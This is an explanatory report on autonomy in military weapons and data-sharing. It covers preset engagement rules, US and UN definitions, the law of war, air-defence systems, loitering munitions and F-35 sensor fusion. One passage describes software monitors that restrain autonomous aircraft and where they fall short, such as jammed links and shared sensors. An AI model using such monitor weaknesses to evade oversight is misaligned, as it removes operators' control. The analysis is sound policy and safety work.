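# Autonomous weapons and automated information release in military operations: human judgement, preset procedures and accountability

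## What is decided in advance, and what people still decide

Armed forces use machines that act on rules people wrote beforehand. Some of these rules determine when a weapon fires. Others determine how a system sorts and labels what its sensors detect, and which ships, networks or countries receive the result. Public debate has mostly been about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The automated sorting and sharing of data gets much less attention, but it can also lead to the use of force, because whoever receives the data may fire at what they describe.

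A warship can automate both its weapons and its release of information at the same time. Suppose a frigate is about to enter waters where an enemy has anti-ship missiles. A missile that skims the waves comes over the ship's radar horizon at perhaps 25 to 30 kilometres and, at just under the speed of sound, arrives about a minute and a half later. Supersonic missiles arrive much sooner. An operator has little time to notice the missile, report it, get an order and act on it, and several missiles at once would make this harder. So the crew set the ship's defences to fire automatically on fast, low, incoming objects. They also join a tactical data link, a radio network on which ships and aircraft exchange tracks. A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and presumed identity. An allied destroyer over the horizon receives the frigate's tracks and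 may fire at the objects they describe.

The frigate can now fire an interceptor or send a track to an ally without anyone aboard approving each one. The first is weapon release, the moment at which a weapon fires, drops or commits to a target. The second is information release, the passing of data from one platform, network or state to another that may then act on it. Both run on presets, which are rules, thresholds or parameters that people fix before use and a machine later applies without further approval. For example, somebody chose the speed above which something counts as "fast", and somebody approved the category of data that the frigate may send to the ally.

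If the frigate's own gun fires at the wrong object, the crew who set the rule are on the ship that fired. But if the frigate sends an ally the wrong identification for an object, one navy set the rule and another fires the missile. The allied officer may decide carefully whether to fire but still rely on an identification that no person checked.

Policies on autonomous weapons largely leave out that second case. The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That boundary is open to argument. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes NATO's glossary, which includes "all related equipment" in a weapon system. A data link that feeds a gun is surely related to that gun, but it is harder to classify a link that feeds somebody else's gun.

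### Five steps, and a preset for each

Militaries divide an attack into steps and often call the whole sequence the kill chain. Services count the steps differently, but five are enough to follow the frigate example: detect, identify, decide, engage and assess.

Detection was automated long ago. When a radar return crosses a preset threshold, the system opens a track. With a high threshold, the system misses small or slow objects, while with a low one it fills the screen with birds and wave tops. People still choose where to look and whether to switch the radar on.

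Identification means determining what the track is. An operator can consider its speed, height and course, its reply, if any, to the ship's electronic query, and whether an airliner should be in that airspace. Alternatively, the system can apply preset criteria to the same information and label the track friendly, neutral or hostile. Every later step depends on this label. Identification is also a natural point for releasing information to another ship. If the frigate sends the labelled track to the destroyer, the destroyer's sequence starts at the third step and relies on the frigate's identification for the second.

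Most of the dispute is about the next step, when somebody has to decide whether to attack a particular object at a particular moment with a particular weapon. Without a preset procedure, an officer gives an order about the object on the screen, whereas under a preset the officer has given an order some hours earlier about a class of objects, and the machine finds objects in that class.

Engagement covers aiming, timing and guidance, and machines do much of it even in weapons that nobody calls autonomous. A homing missile steers itself.

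Assessment means determining whether the shot worked and whether to fire again. A preset can handle part of this, for instance by ordering a second shot if the track is still closing. People judge whether the target was the right one to shoot at, usually later. On the data link, assessment also requires a person or system to tell the destroyer when the frigate corrects a mistaken label, preferably before the destroyer fires.

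A preset procedure can replace a person at every step or only at some. Saying that "a human decides" is not very informative unless the reader also knows which step that person handles and what they received from the earlier steps.

### What the labels mean

The directive's categories depend on who selects the target. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

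A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The system may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Fire-and-forget missiles that find their target only after launch also count, if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it activates. This condition depends on how crews use the missile, which has no means of checking whether they met it.

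Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." Some of these systems are operator-supervised, which means they are designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

The directive's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. "Fast, low, incoming" describes a type, so when the frigate's system finds a target that fits the description and fires, the system has selected the target, regardless of what the crew entered beforehand. In automatic mode the frigate's defences are therefore an autonomous weapon system, and an operator-supervised one as long as the crew can stop them. The directive allows such systems to defend crewed platforms against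 sudden or massed attack by materiel targets without the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need.

"Automatic" has no entry in the directive's glossary. In ordinary use the word suggests a simple, fixed response to a trigger, like a landmine's, while "autonomous" suggests something cleverer. The American definition ignores cleverness. A crude gun that picks its own targets is autonomous, and a very sophisticated missile that goes only where an operator sent it is not. (Mines would seem to fit the definition too, but the directive excludes them by name.)

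All of this wording dates from January 2023. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so details may change. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) argues for tightening the categories rather than replacing them.

Another set of terms describes the person's role. A human is in the loop if each engagement needs their approval, on the loop if they can only stop it, and out of the loop if they can do neither. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is inexact because the loop terms describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes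 the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. A change of settings or orders could presumably move the same drone from one category to the other.

An operation can also have more than one loop, which is easy to overlook when using the loop terms. The frigate's crew are on the loop for their own guns but may be out of the loop for the tracks that go to the ally. The ally's officer must approve each shot and so is in the loop, but is approving a target that the frigate's preset identified.

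Official language does not always make these distinctions clear. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, described American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The revision calls current practice "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each engagement, and the plainest example of why is a ship defending itself in automatic mode.

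### Why the definition is still open

States have argued for more than a decade about how to define autonomous weapons, at the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Agreement is difficult partly because the definition determines which weapons any later rule will cover, and governments can be expected to consider whether it includes weapons they already own.

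Wide definitions of autonomous weapons require only that the weapon select and engage targets by itself. The United States uses a definition of this kind, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the law of war. These definitions cover a good deal of old equipment. Lundgren and Wood list landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radars. The Israeli Harpy drone was hunting radars in the early 1990s. Lundgren and Wood think the breadth is useful for basic norms but unhelpful for nearly everything else. They point out that a strict reader could extend such a definition to a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. That example seems strained, because a chatbot would first have to count as a weapon.

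Narrow definitions also require a further ability, usually something like understanding or learning. British doctrine of 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It is hard to see which country had any under that definition. Later British doctrine softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood object to another narrow definition, by the scholars Taddeo and Blanchard, because it includes the ability of weapons to alter their own programming. Weapons with that ability could hardly pass a legal review, so autonomous weapons would be unlawful by definition. The objection is a little harsh, since the definition as they quote it makes that ability optional, but the general worry is sound. A narrow definition can leave nothing to discuss, because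 it covers only weapons that nobody has or that nobody may lawfully have.

The GGE's December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), stated that a weapon stays within the characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target beforehand. At the final session in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said he understood the revised text to classify a system by what it is capable of, whatever its designers intended. He distinguished a group of targets that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system determines which objects to engage. Setting only such a class does not take the system out of the category. This position is very close to the American one.

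The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. States still do not fully agree on a definition. The chair called the text a "working characterization", and Türkiye recorded that it took the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The ICRC (2026) had called the draft version "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. Lundgren and Wood find the adopted wording far too broad, because it covers systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, and falling debris from an intercepted missile can kill people.

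States also disagree about whether to keep the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a civil society group that follows the talks, named China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among those who wanted to keep it. It also reported that France asked for a wide characterization, and that several delegations stressed that including a weapon does not mean prohibiting it. That distinction probably did much to make a wide text acceptable. It also moves the argument to the prohibitions, on which the CCW has made less progress. Anews's *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

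### Three duties in the law of war

Existing law governs the attack, whichever label is used. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how parties fight armed conflicts, puts three duties on those who attack. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully of any treaty. "Attack" includes defensive fire, so firing in defence does not exempt the frigate's guns.

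Distinction is the duty, stated in Article 48, to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities, and forbids indiscriminate attacks. Article 52 defines military objectives as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object can therefore become a military objective, or stop being one, after a preset is chosen but before the weapon fires.

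Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, and Article 57 repeats the test for those who plan or decide on attacks. They must weigh the harm they expect against the advantage they expect, and there is no agreed formula for converting one into the other.

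Article 57 requires precautions in attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. How much of this can be done in advance is a large question that needs separate treatment.

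Most states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. Customary law binds them instead. Lawyers widely accept the core of all three duties as custom, though not every detail of the Protocol's wording. Türkiye relied on this difference in September 2026, when it told the GGE that accepting the report's formulations did not mean acknowledging them as settled custom, according to the United Nations transcript. At sea, these articles apply in full only where the fighting may affect civilians on land. Otherwise the customary law of naval warfare applies, together with a general duty in Article 57 to take all reasonable precautions. For the frigate and its ally, this means that the ship that made the track and the ship that fires on it may be bound by different treaty texts.

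### A decision taken earlier

The frigate is in some respects an easy case, because little else in the sky behaves like an anti-ship missile and the crew who wrote the rule are still aboard and watching. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up to seek cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The commander selected a specific target group, but that group may no longer exist, and no one is watching to check.

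Some governments and lawyers would treat the earlier authorization as enough if it sets good limits. Türkiye told the GGE that it did not read the text as ruling out autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a human had already authorized. Others hold that part of the judgement can be made only once there is an actual target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person or object the weapon selects, so nobody can fully meet it when switching the weapon on. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" go further and want people to keep real influence over each use of force.

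They can all agree that a person made a decision at some point, but they disagree about what that decision covers. The question is whether it is still a human decision when a machine later carries it out in circumstances nobody has seen.

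## How weapons fire on preset instructions

Weapons have acted on preset instructions for much longer than people have debated them. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), former deputy defense secretary Robert Work begins the American history of these weapons in May 1943, with a torpedo that detected the noise of German submarines and steered towards it. Later weapons differ mostly in how much of the choice of target they leave to the machine, with an ordinary bomb leaving almost none.

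### Bombs and mines

Before an attack on a bridge, for example, the ground crew or the pilot enters the type of bomb, how many to drop and the spacing between them. The pilot then marks the bridge on a display and holds down a button to consent to the release. The aircraft's computer measures speed, height, attitude and distance to the bridge, adds an estimate of the wind, and keeps recalculating where a bomb would land if released now. When that point reaches the bridge, the computer releases the bomb, so it chooses only the exact moment of release. Until then, the pilot can stop the release by letting go of the button.

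Some bombs select individual targets after they are dropped. According to CNAS, the American CBU-105 guides itself over a group of vehicles and scatters 40 submunitions, each of which can find and attack an armoured vehicle using laser and infrared sensors. American forces used it in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous under American policy because the aircrew choose the group of vehicles, but no person chooses which vehicle each submunition hits. Nobody can realistically stop a submunition either, because it strikes within seconds of being scattered.

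People choose where to lay a mine, then wait for a target to reach it. The classic naval contact mine has soft metal horns. When a hull bends a horn, a glass tube inside breaks and releases a liquid that activates a small battery, which fires the charge. The mine detects only contact, but the minelayers set one criterion for its targets by choosing its depth, so boats with too shallow a draught to touch it pass over safely.

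An influence mine has sensors for a ship's magnetic field, its noise or the change in water pressure as it passes. Before laying it, the crew can set how strong the signal must be, how long the mine waits before arming, how many ships may pass before it fires and when it shuts itself down. Some models can receive a coded signal to switch off. For the others, somebody has to go and sweep them. (A 1907 convention already forbids anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose.)

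The American CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, was anchored in deep water and held a torpedo. Its sonar logic screened out surface ships, and the mine released the torpedo only when it detected a hostile submarine. CNAS rates the risk of hitting a wrong target as extremely low, because there were no civilian objects at that depth and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Much of that safety came from charts and the emptiness of the deep sea, so a mine with the same sonar logic would have been more dangerous in busier waters.

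### Guns and missiles that defend

Automatic fire is most common in air defence. *Meaning-less human control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) studied automation in 28 air defence systems. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems, though not all of these systems have a fully automatic mode. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the American Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis among weapons that can pick a target and fire at it once certain conditions are met, without a person triggering each shot.

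The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars, which the US Navy has put on ships since 1980 as a last defence against missiles. The crew choose the mode and can adjust the highest and lowest speeds that count as a threat. A search radar measures each contact's distance, bearing, speed, heading and height. The computer discards contacts that are moving away, are outside the speed limits or can no longer turn far enough to hit the ship. If a contact remains, the mount swings towards it, and a narrower, more precise radar takes over at about 8 km. At about 2 km the gun fires by itself or, in the other setting, the system recommends firing to an operator. The radar also follows the outgoing shells so the system can correct its aim. Watts told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the version on British ships can detect, track and engage missiles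 without immediate human supervision once it is in automatic mode.

An operator can take the gun out of automatic mode, but a missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers 2 km in less than seven seconds, so anyone who wants to stop a shot should do so before the missile is that close.

Those tests establish how a contact moves but do not identify it. In an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreck, which still registered as a threat. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on another American ship targeted a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships release to confuse missiles, and four rounds hit the battleship that had released it. The system can also fail to fire at a real threat. When an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the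 USS Stark in 1987, the ship's Phalanx was in standby because nobody expected an attack, and 37 sailors died.

The Patriot is the US Army's mobile air defence system, with a radar and interceptor missiles. Soldiers set up the battery, choose its mode and watch the screens. The system measures the speed and height of each object it tracks and, for an aircraft, checks its reply to an electronic query. If these match the stored profile of an enemy aircraft or missile, the system displays the object as hostile. In semi-automatic mode the operator must then approve the engagement, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator intervenes.

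Both modes can use the same measurements and the same classification. The main difference is what happens if the operator does nothing, so it is important that operators know which mode they are in. The American directive on autonomy in weapons, as reproduced in Scharre's annotated copy (2023), requires the controls to show clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

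John Hawley, a psychologist whose involvement with Patriot began in the late 1970s, wrote in a 2017 paper for CNAS that the system's semi-automatic mode is only slightly more automated than its immediate predecessor. The automatic mode was a bigger change. Armed Forces Journal's *appropriate autonomy* gives the usual reason for such a mode: a salvo of missiles can exceed what people can handle. Accounts disagree about which mode was on when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021) reports that the battery that hit a British Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, which required approval to fire, while other accounts describe supervised automatic operation.

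Crews of American cruisers and destroyers load their combat system, Aegis, with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules under which the system identifies or engages contacts that meet set criteria. The criteria can include a contact's position, height, course and speed, how close it will pass to the ship, its presumed identity, its reply to an electronic identification query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Crews prepare the statements before a deployment, based on what they know of the threats in the area, and are supposed to revise them when the ship moves to another region.

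The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval technical manuals that is not specific to Aegis, describes the same arrangement in general terms, with people inserting doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions". Enlisted sailors as well as officers do this kind of preparation. The U.S. Navy (2025) lists developing pre-planned responses for air warfare among a chief petty officer's tasks. These responses differ from doctrine statements, but people also decide on them before the contact appears.

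According to published descriptions, Aegis has several engagement modes. In manual mode, people direct each engagement. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at any target that meets the conditions in the active statements unless someone breaks off the engagement. The US Navy normally has a person act before the ship fires. A person can also disable the launchers with a keyed switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, without using the software.

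### One rule, two contacts

An invented rule shows how this works. Suppose that the frigate from the earlier example has an Aegis-style system and that her officers expect missiles from the west. They load this statement:

*If an air contact lies between bearings 220 and 320 degrees, is within 25 km, flies below 50 m and faster than 250 metres per second, will pass within 1 km of the ship, and gives no friendly reply, then label it a hostile missile and fire two interceptors.*

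An hour later the radar picks up two contacts.

| Condition | Contact A | Contact B |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing 220 to 320 degrees | 262, meets | 275, meets |
| Within 25 km | 24 km, meets | 23 km, meets |
| Below 50 m | 6 m, meets | 40 m, meets |
| Faster than 250 m/s | 290 m/s, meets | 243 m/s, **fails** |
| Will pass within 1 km | 0.2 km, meets | 0.6 km, meets |
| No friendly reply | none, meets | none, meets |
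| Result | labelled hostile, ship fires | no label, no shot |

Contact A meets every condition, so the ship fires. Contact B misses the speed condition by 7 metres per second, so it stays on the screen as an unknown, and an operator has to deal with it in the time left.

B might be an allied jet returning low with a broken transponder, in which case the speed condition has just prevented the ship from firing on it. It might also be a slower type of anti-ship missile, since some fly at about that speed. The rule cannot distinguish the two, so if the officers lower the threshold to 230, the ship will fire at either one. At 250 it fires at neither, but it would still fire at the jet if the pilot sped up a little. The height condition could do the most to protect aircraft, because hardly any pilot flies at 6 m. A limit of 15 m would exclude the jet at almost any speed, but it would also exclude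 missiles that fly higher than that.

Most of the human judgement goes into setting those numbers. For each one, officers estimate in advance what else will be flying there on the day.

A real ship also has more than one statement active. If another statement labels everything inside an air corridor as neutral, and contact A crosses that corridor, someone must already have decided which label prevails. Aegis operators interviewed in 2019 said they distrusted automatic operation partly because they didn't fully understand how their statements interact. A badly chosen 250 is also wrong on every ship in a squadron that has loaded it. CNAS points out that different people rarely make exactly the same error at once, whereas many copies of one system can all fail the same way.

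### How much time there is

Defenders of automatic modes appeal to time, and for the frigate the time is easy to work out. Radar waves bend slightly over the horizon, so the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a low object is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with the heights in metres.

For a radar at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one at 900 metres per second in about 31.

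The crew cannot use all of that time, because the system needs several radar returns to establish a reliable track and the interceptor has to fly out to meet the missile. The table below assumes 10 seconds for the track and an average interceptor speed of 800 metres per second. These are round figures for illustration and do not describe any particular ship. The table shows how much time people have left to notice, report, check and order, depending on how far from the ship the interceptor is to meet the missile.

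| | 300 m/s, meeting at 12 km | 300 m/s, meeting at 4 km | 900 m/s, meeting at 12 km | 900 m/s, meeting at 4 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile reaches meeting point after | 52 s | 79 s | 17 s | 26 s |
| Less tracking | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 15 s | 15 s minus 10 s = 5 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| Left for people | 27 s | 64 s | −8 s | 11 s |

A practised crew could approve each shot against one slow missile, and might have time for a second if the first missed. Against one fast missile, they have 11 seconds for a single late shot. If four arrive together, the crew must make four such decisions in the same 11 seconds. A preset removes nearly all of the human time because the crew has decided in advance what to look for and ordered the response. Saving that time is the only reason to switch it on before the missile appears.

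As the −8 shows, a preset would not let the ship meet the fast missile at 12 km, even if the decision took no time. Earlier warning would help. For a radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m, the same formula gives a detection range of about 235 km, at which the slow missile is still 13 minutes away. If a data link sends that radar picture to the frigate, her officers have time to think. The argument from time is therefore strong for a lone ship with a mast radar but much weaker for a fleet with aircraft overhead, unless the missiles come in large numbers.

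### Weapons that search for a target

The argument that people have too little time to decide hardly applies to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that can circle for hours before it attacks. The Harpy is a small aircraft that attacks radars by diving into them. Before launch, its operators enter the search area and load a library of the radar types it may attack. While it circles the area, a receiver measures the frequency and pulse pattern of any radar transmitting below. If these match an entry in the library, the Harpy dives at the radar and explodes. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off the dive and resume its search. If it finds no target, it destroys itself at the end of its flight.

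According to published descriptions, the original Harpy has no link back to its operators, so after launch they can't see what it has found or call it off. There is plenty of time for a person to decide whether to strike, but the operators are too far away to see the target. The weapon's library of radar signals covers the type of radar but not what is near it.

The United States developed weapons of this kind and then abandoned them. CNAS describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which flew to a ship's expected location and, if it found nothing there, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. It was never used in combat and has left service. A later design, the LOCAAS, could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy anything that matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon did not field it because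 leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing rose too much as searches covered more area and lasted longer. A data link would have let a person check the targets, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack.

### Stored signatures and learned recognition

An influence mine, a Harpy and a LOCAAS all compare a measurement with entries that people stored. A reviewer can examine these entries one at a time. If the weapon hits the wrong object, an investigator with the records has a good chance of finding out which entry matched and why.

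A program that has learned to recognise targets from data works differently from one that follows written rules. Developers collect many thousands of images, people mark the ones that show a tank, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until its answers mostly agree with the marks. The program then gives each new image a score, such as 0.91 for "tank". A crew can still preset the score required for an attack, such as above 0.90, but nobody has written down which features raise the score, and the program contains no rule about tracks or a turret. If most of the tanks in the training images stood in mud, mud may raise the score too. Testers can discover this only by trying images, and they cannot cover every location and season.

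Testers can measure how often the program is wrong, but even when its error rates are low, most of the vehicles it marks as tanks can be something else. Suppose that at the chosen threshold a program identifies 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. In a desert with 10 tanks and 50 other vehicles, it will mark on average 9.5 tanks and 0.5 other vehicles. In a town with 10 tanks and 2,000 other vehicles, the same program at the same threshold will mark as many tanks but about 20 other vehicles, so roughly two thirds of its marks will be wrong. A stored signature with the same error rates would do just as badly, but it is harder to predict when a learned program's error rates will change.

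Work is fairly optimistic and expects better recognition to make weapons more discriminating, but he also warns commanders about the "current brittleness" of AI in unexpected circumstances. Scharre links new wording in the 2023 directive to the spread of deep learning, the method behind most learned recognition, because it is often hard to explain what a deep learning program has done.

### Attacks that finish without a link

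Small attack drones brought learned recognition into ordinary use. Typically a pilot flies the drone by its camera, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then steers the drone towards the vehicle by keeping the marked part of the image centred. If jamming or a hill cuts the radio link in the last few hundred metres, the pilot can no longer abort the attack. The drone carries on, and its fuze fires the charge on or near impact.

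In this form a person chooses the target seconds before the strike, and under the American definition the drone is semi-autonomous, much like an older homing missile. That definition no longer fits if the drone loses its link earlier and then searches for any vehicle that its program classifies as a tank. The two attacks may look identical from the ground and leave identical-looking wreckage, which makes claims about autonomous attacks very hard to check.

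In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, in which drones had pursued retreating forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel wrote that such systems could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it described as "fire, forget and find". Many news reports treated this as the first time a machine had hunted people down by itself. But the panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had attacked or killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to select the target. The report is decent evidence that the drone was in Libya, but poor evidence of how anyone used it there.

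The evidence for Ukraine is better, but most of it concerns the narrower functions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes automatic target recognition and help with navigation as already routine there. It also states that, "despite the marketing noise", nobody has fielded a drone that takes a goal and does everything else itself. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* cites reports, one from 2023, that Ukrainian loitering munitions strike without human approval in the final stage. That wording could describe a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot marked or one that picked the vehicle itself. The first is well supported, but the drone's own records of a particular strike would help establish the second, and neither side has much reason to publish them.

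Russia's V2U drone is the most likely exception. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous" but also ranks it as only the closest anyone has come to full autonomy, which is slightly inconsistent. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. An enemy's account should carry more weight than a sales brochure, but this one does not show how often the drone has chosen a target in combat.

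Drones are not necessarily autonomous. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only unmanned machines, reportedly the first offensive operation to do so. People controlled the ground vehicles remotely throughout.

### Limits written into American software

The US Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must end it or get further input from an operator. Engineers have to build these rules into the weapon's software in advance.

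The best current example is the US Air Force's programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), written by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at West Point, describes the standard framework for their software, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture. The government owns the framework, which fixes the interfaces between an aircraft and the software that flies its missions, so that the Air Force can put one company's software into another company's aircraft. The Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had validated the framework on several of these aircraft, and in April it asked for nearly $1 billion to buy the first batch.

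Developers pair such programs with a separate monitor that checks the aircraft's behaviour during flight against limits engineers have tested beforehand. If the program goes outside those limits, the monitor can constrain it, switch to a simpler fallback mode or hand control back to a human operator. The monitor also follows preset instructions, but these restrain the aircraft and never trigger an attack.

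The tests so far have covered flying. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace ran its Sidekick program on a General Atomics aircraft for four hours while an operator on the ground gave high-level commands and could intervene. In April, a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. The Lieber Institute reports no weapon release in either test. The tests support the makers' claims that the software is compatible and that an operator can supervise it in a test. They do not show how well this would work in combat, where one operator may have to watch several aircraft while an enemy jams the link through which the monitor would hand back control.

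Mako sees further difficulties in company software that the government cannot fully inspect and in updates that arrive faster than reviewers can examine them. Some limits are much easier to check than others. A monitor can check the aircraft's position against a boundary on a map, or its time in the area against a clock. But to determine whether the truck below belongs to an army, the monitor depends on the same sensors and identifications as the program it is checking.

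## How information is sorted and released on preset rules

A ship or weapon often relies on an identification made elsewhere. Suppose an F-35 fighter from the frigate's country is flying well ahead of the ship and detects an aircraft low over the sea. The aircraft is friendly and its transponder has failed, but nobody knows that yet. It may soon appear as a hostile track on the allied destroyer's screen, although nobody has approved the label or its release. People made choices that affected every step, but they made most of them before the F-35 took off.

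### From several sensors to one track

Each of the F-35's sensors gives incomplete information. Aviation Today reported an example from Thomas Frey, chief scientist for information fusion at the jet's maker, Lockheed Martin. If 35 aircraft are nearby, the infrared sensor might detect all of them but measure only their directions. The receivers that listen for radar and radio signals might detect 22, and the jet's radar might detect six. Fusion software works out which measurements come from the same aircraft and combines them into one track per aircraft. It also uses data from other units. For example, two jets that detect the same heat source from different angles can triangulate its position.

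Engineers decided in advance how closely two measurements must agree for the software to join them. If the test is too loose, the software merges two aircraft into one track, and if it is too strict, it splits one aircraft into two tracks. *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* calls keeping false and duplicate tracks off the pilot's display one of the largest challenges in designing the fusion. Engineers also set the sensors' priorities, which favour objects near the jet. An aircraft far from the F-35 may therefore get less attention even if it is close to the destroyer.

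The software must also estimate what each object is. *Combat Air Identification Fusion Algorithm (CAIFA)* (Butler, Baker and colleagues, 2003) describes a prototype that estimates an aircraft's allegiance, nationality, type and intent using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence arrives.

Here is such a calculation with invented numbers. Planners expect one in five unidentified low aircraft in the area to be hostile, which gives odds of 1 to 4. The F-35 then picks up a radar signal that is nine times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from any other, so the software raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. The aircraft also fails to answer an electronic query. Hostile aircraft are three times as likely as others to stay silent, so the odds rise to 27 to 4, or 87%. The software labels the aircraft "hostile" if somebody has set the threshold at 85%, but would leave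 it as "unknown" if the threshold were 90%. In this example the aircraft is not hostile. Even if every estimate is right, the same will be true of about one in eight aircraft with this evidence.

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a second jet receives the radar match from the F-35 and sends it back as its own finding. If the software counts it again, the odds become 243 to 4, or 98%, even though there is no new evidence. According to Aviation Today, the F-35 prevents this by sending other aircraft only what its own sensors have measured. It keeps the combined picture, which includes what Frey calls "rumors" from others, for its own pilot.

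### The stored library

The F-35 recognises a radar signal by comparing it with its mission data file, a library of electromagnetic signatures that helps it tell friend from foe. Colonel Larry Fenner, then commander of the US Air Force wing responsible for these files, described the update process in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. Aircraft record signals in flight and send the data to reprogramming centres after landing. Engineers there examine what has changed, decide whether it warrants an update, and if so rewrite the file and send it out. Air forces used to do this once or twice a year. Fenner wanted software to pick out the unusual signals, but said in late 2024 that he had not yet found a tool that convinced him.

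Military staff, civilians and contractors in a squadron at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida write the library for American jets. British and Australian squadrons do the same work there. In May 2026, another American squadron took over developing and testing mission data for allied users (DVIDS, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*, 2026). Some allies can do more for themselves, and Air Combat Command has reported that Italy completed its first file on its own. But the label a pilot sees over the North Sea may well depend on the judgement of an American engineer in Florida.

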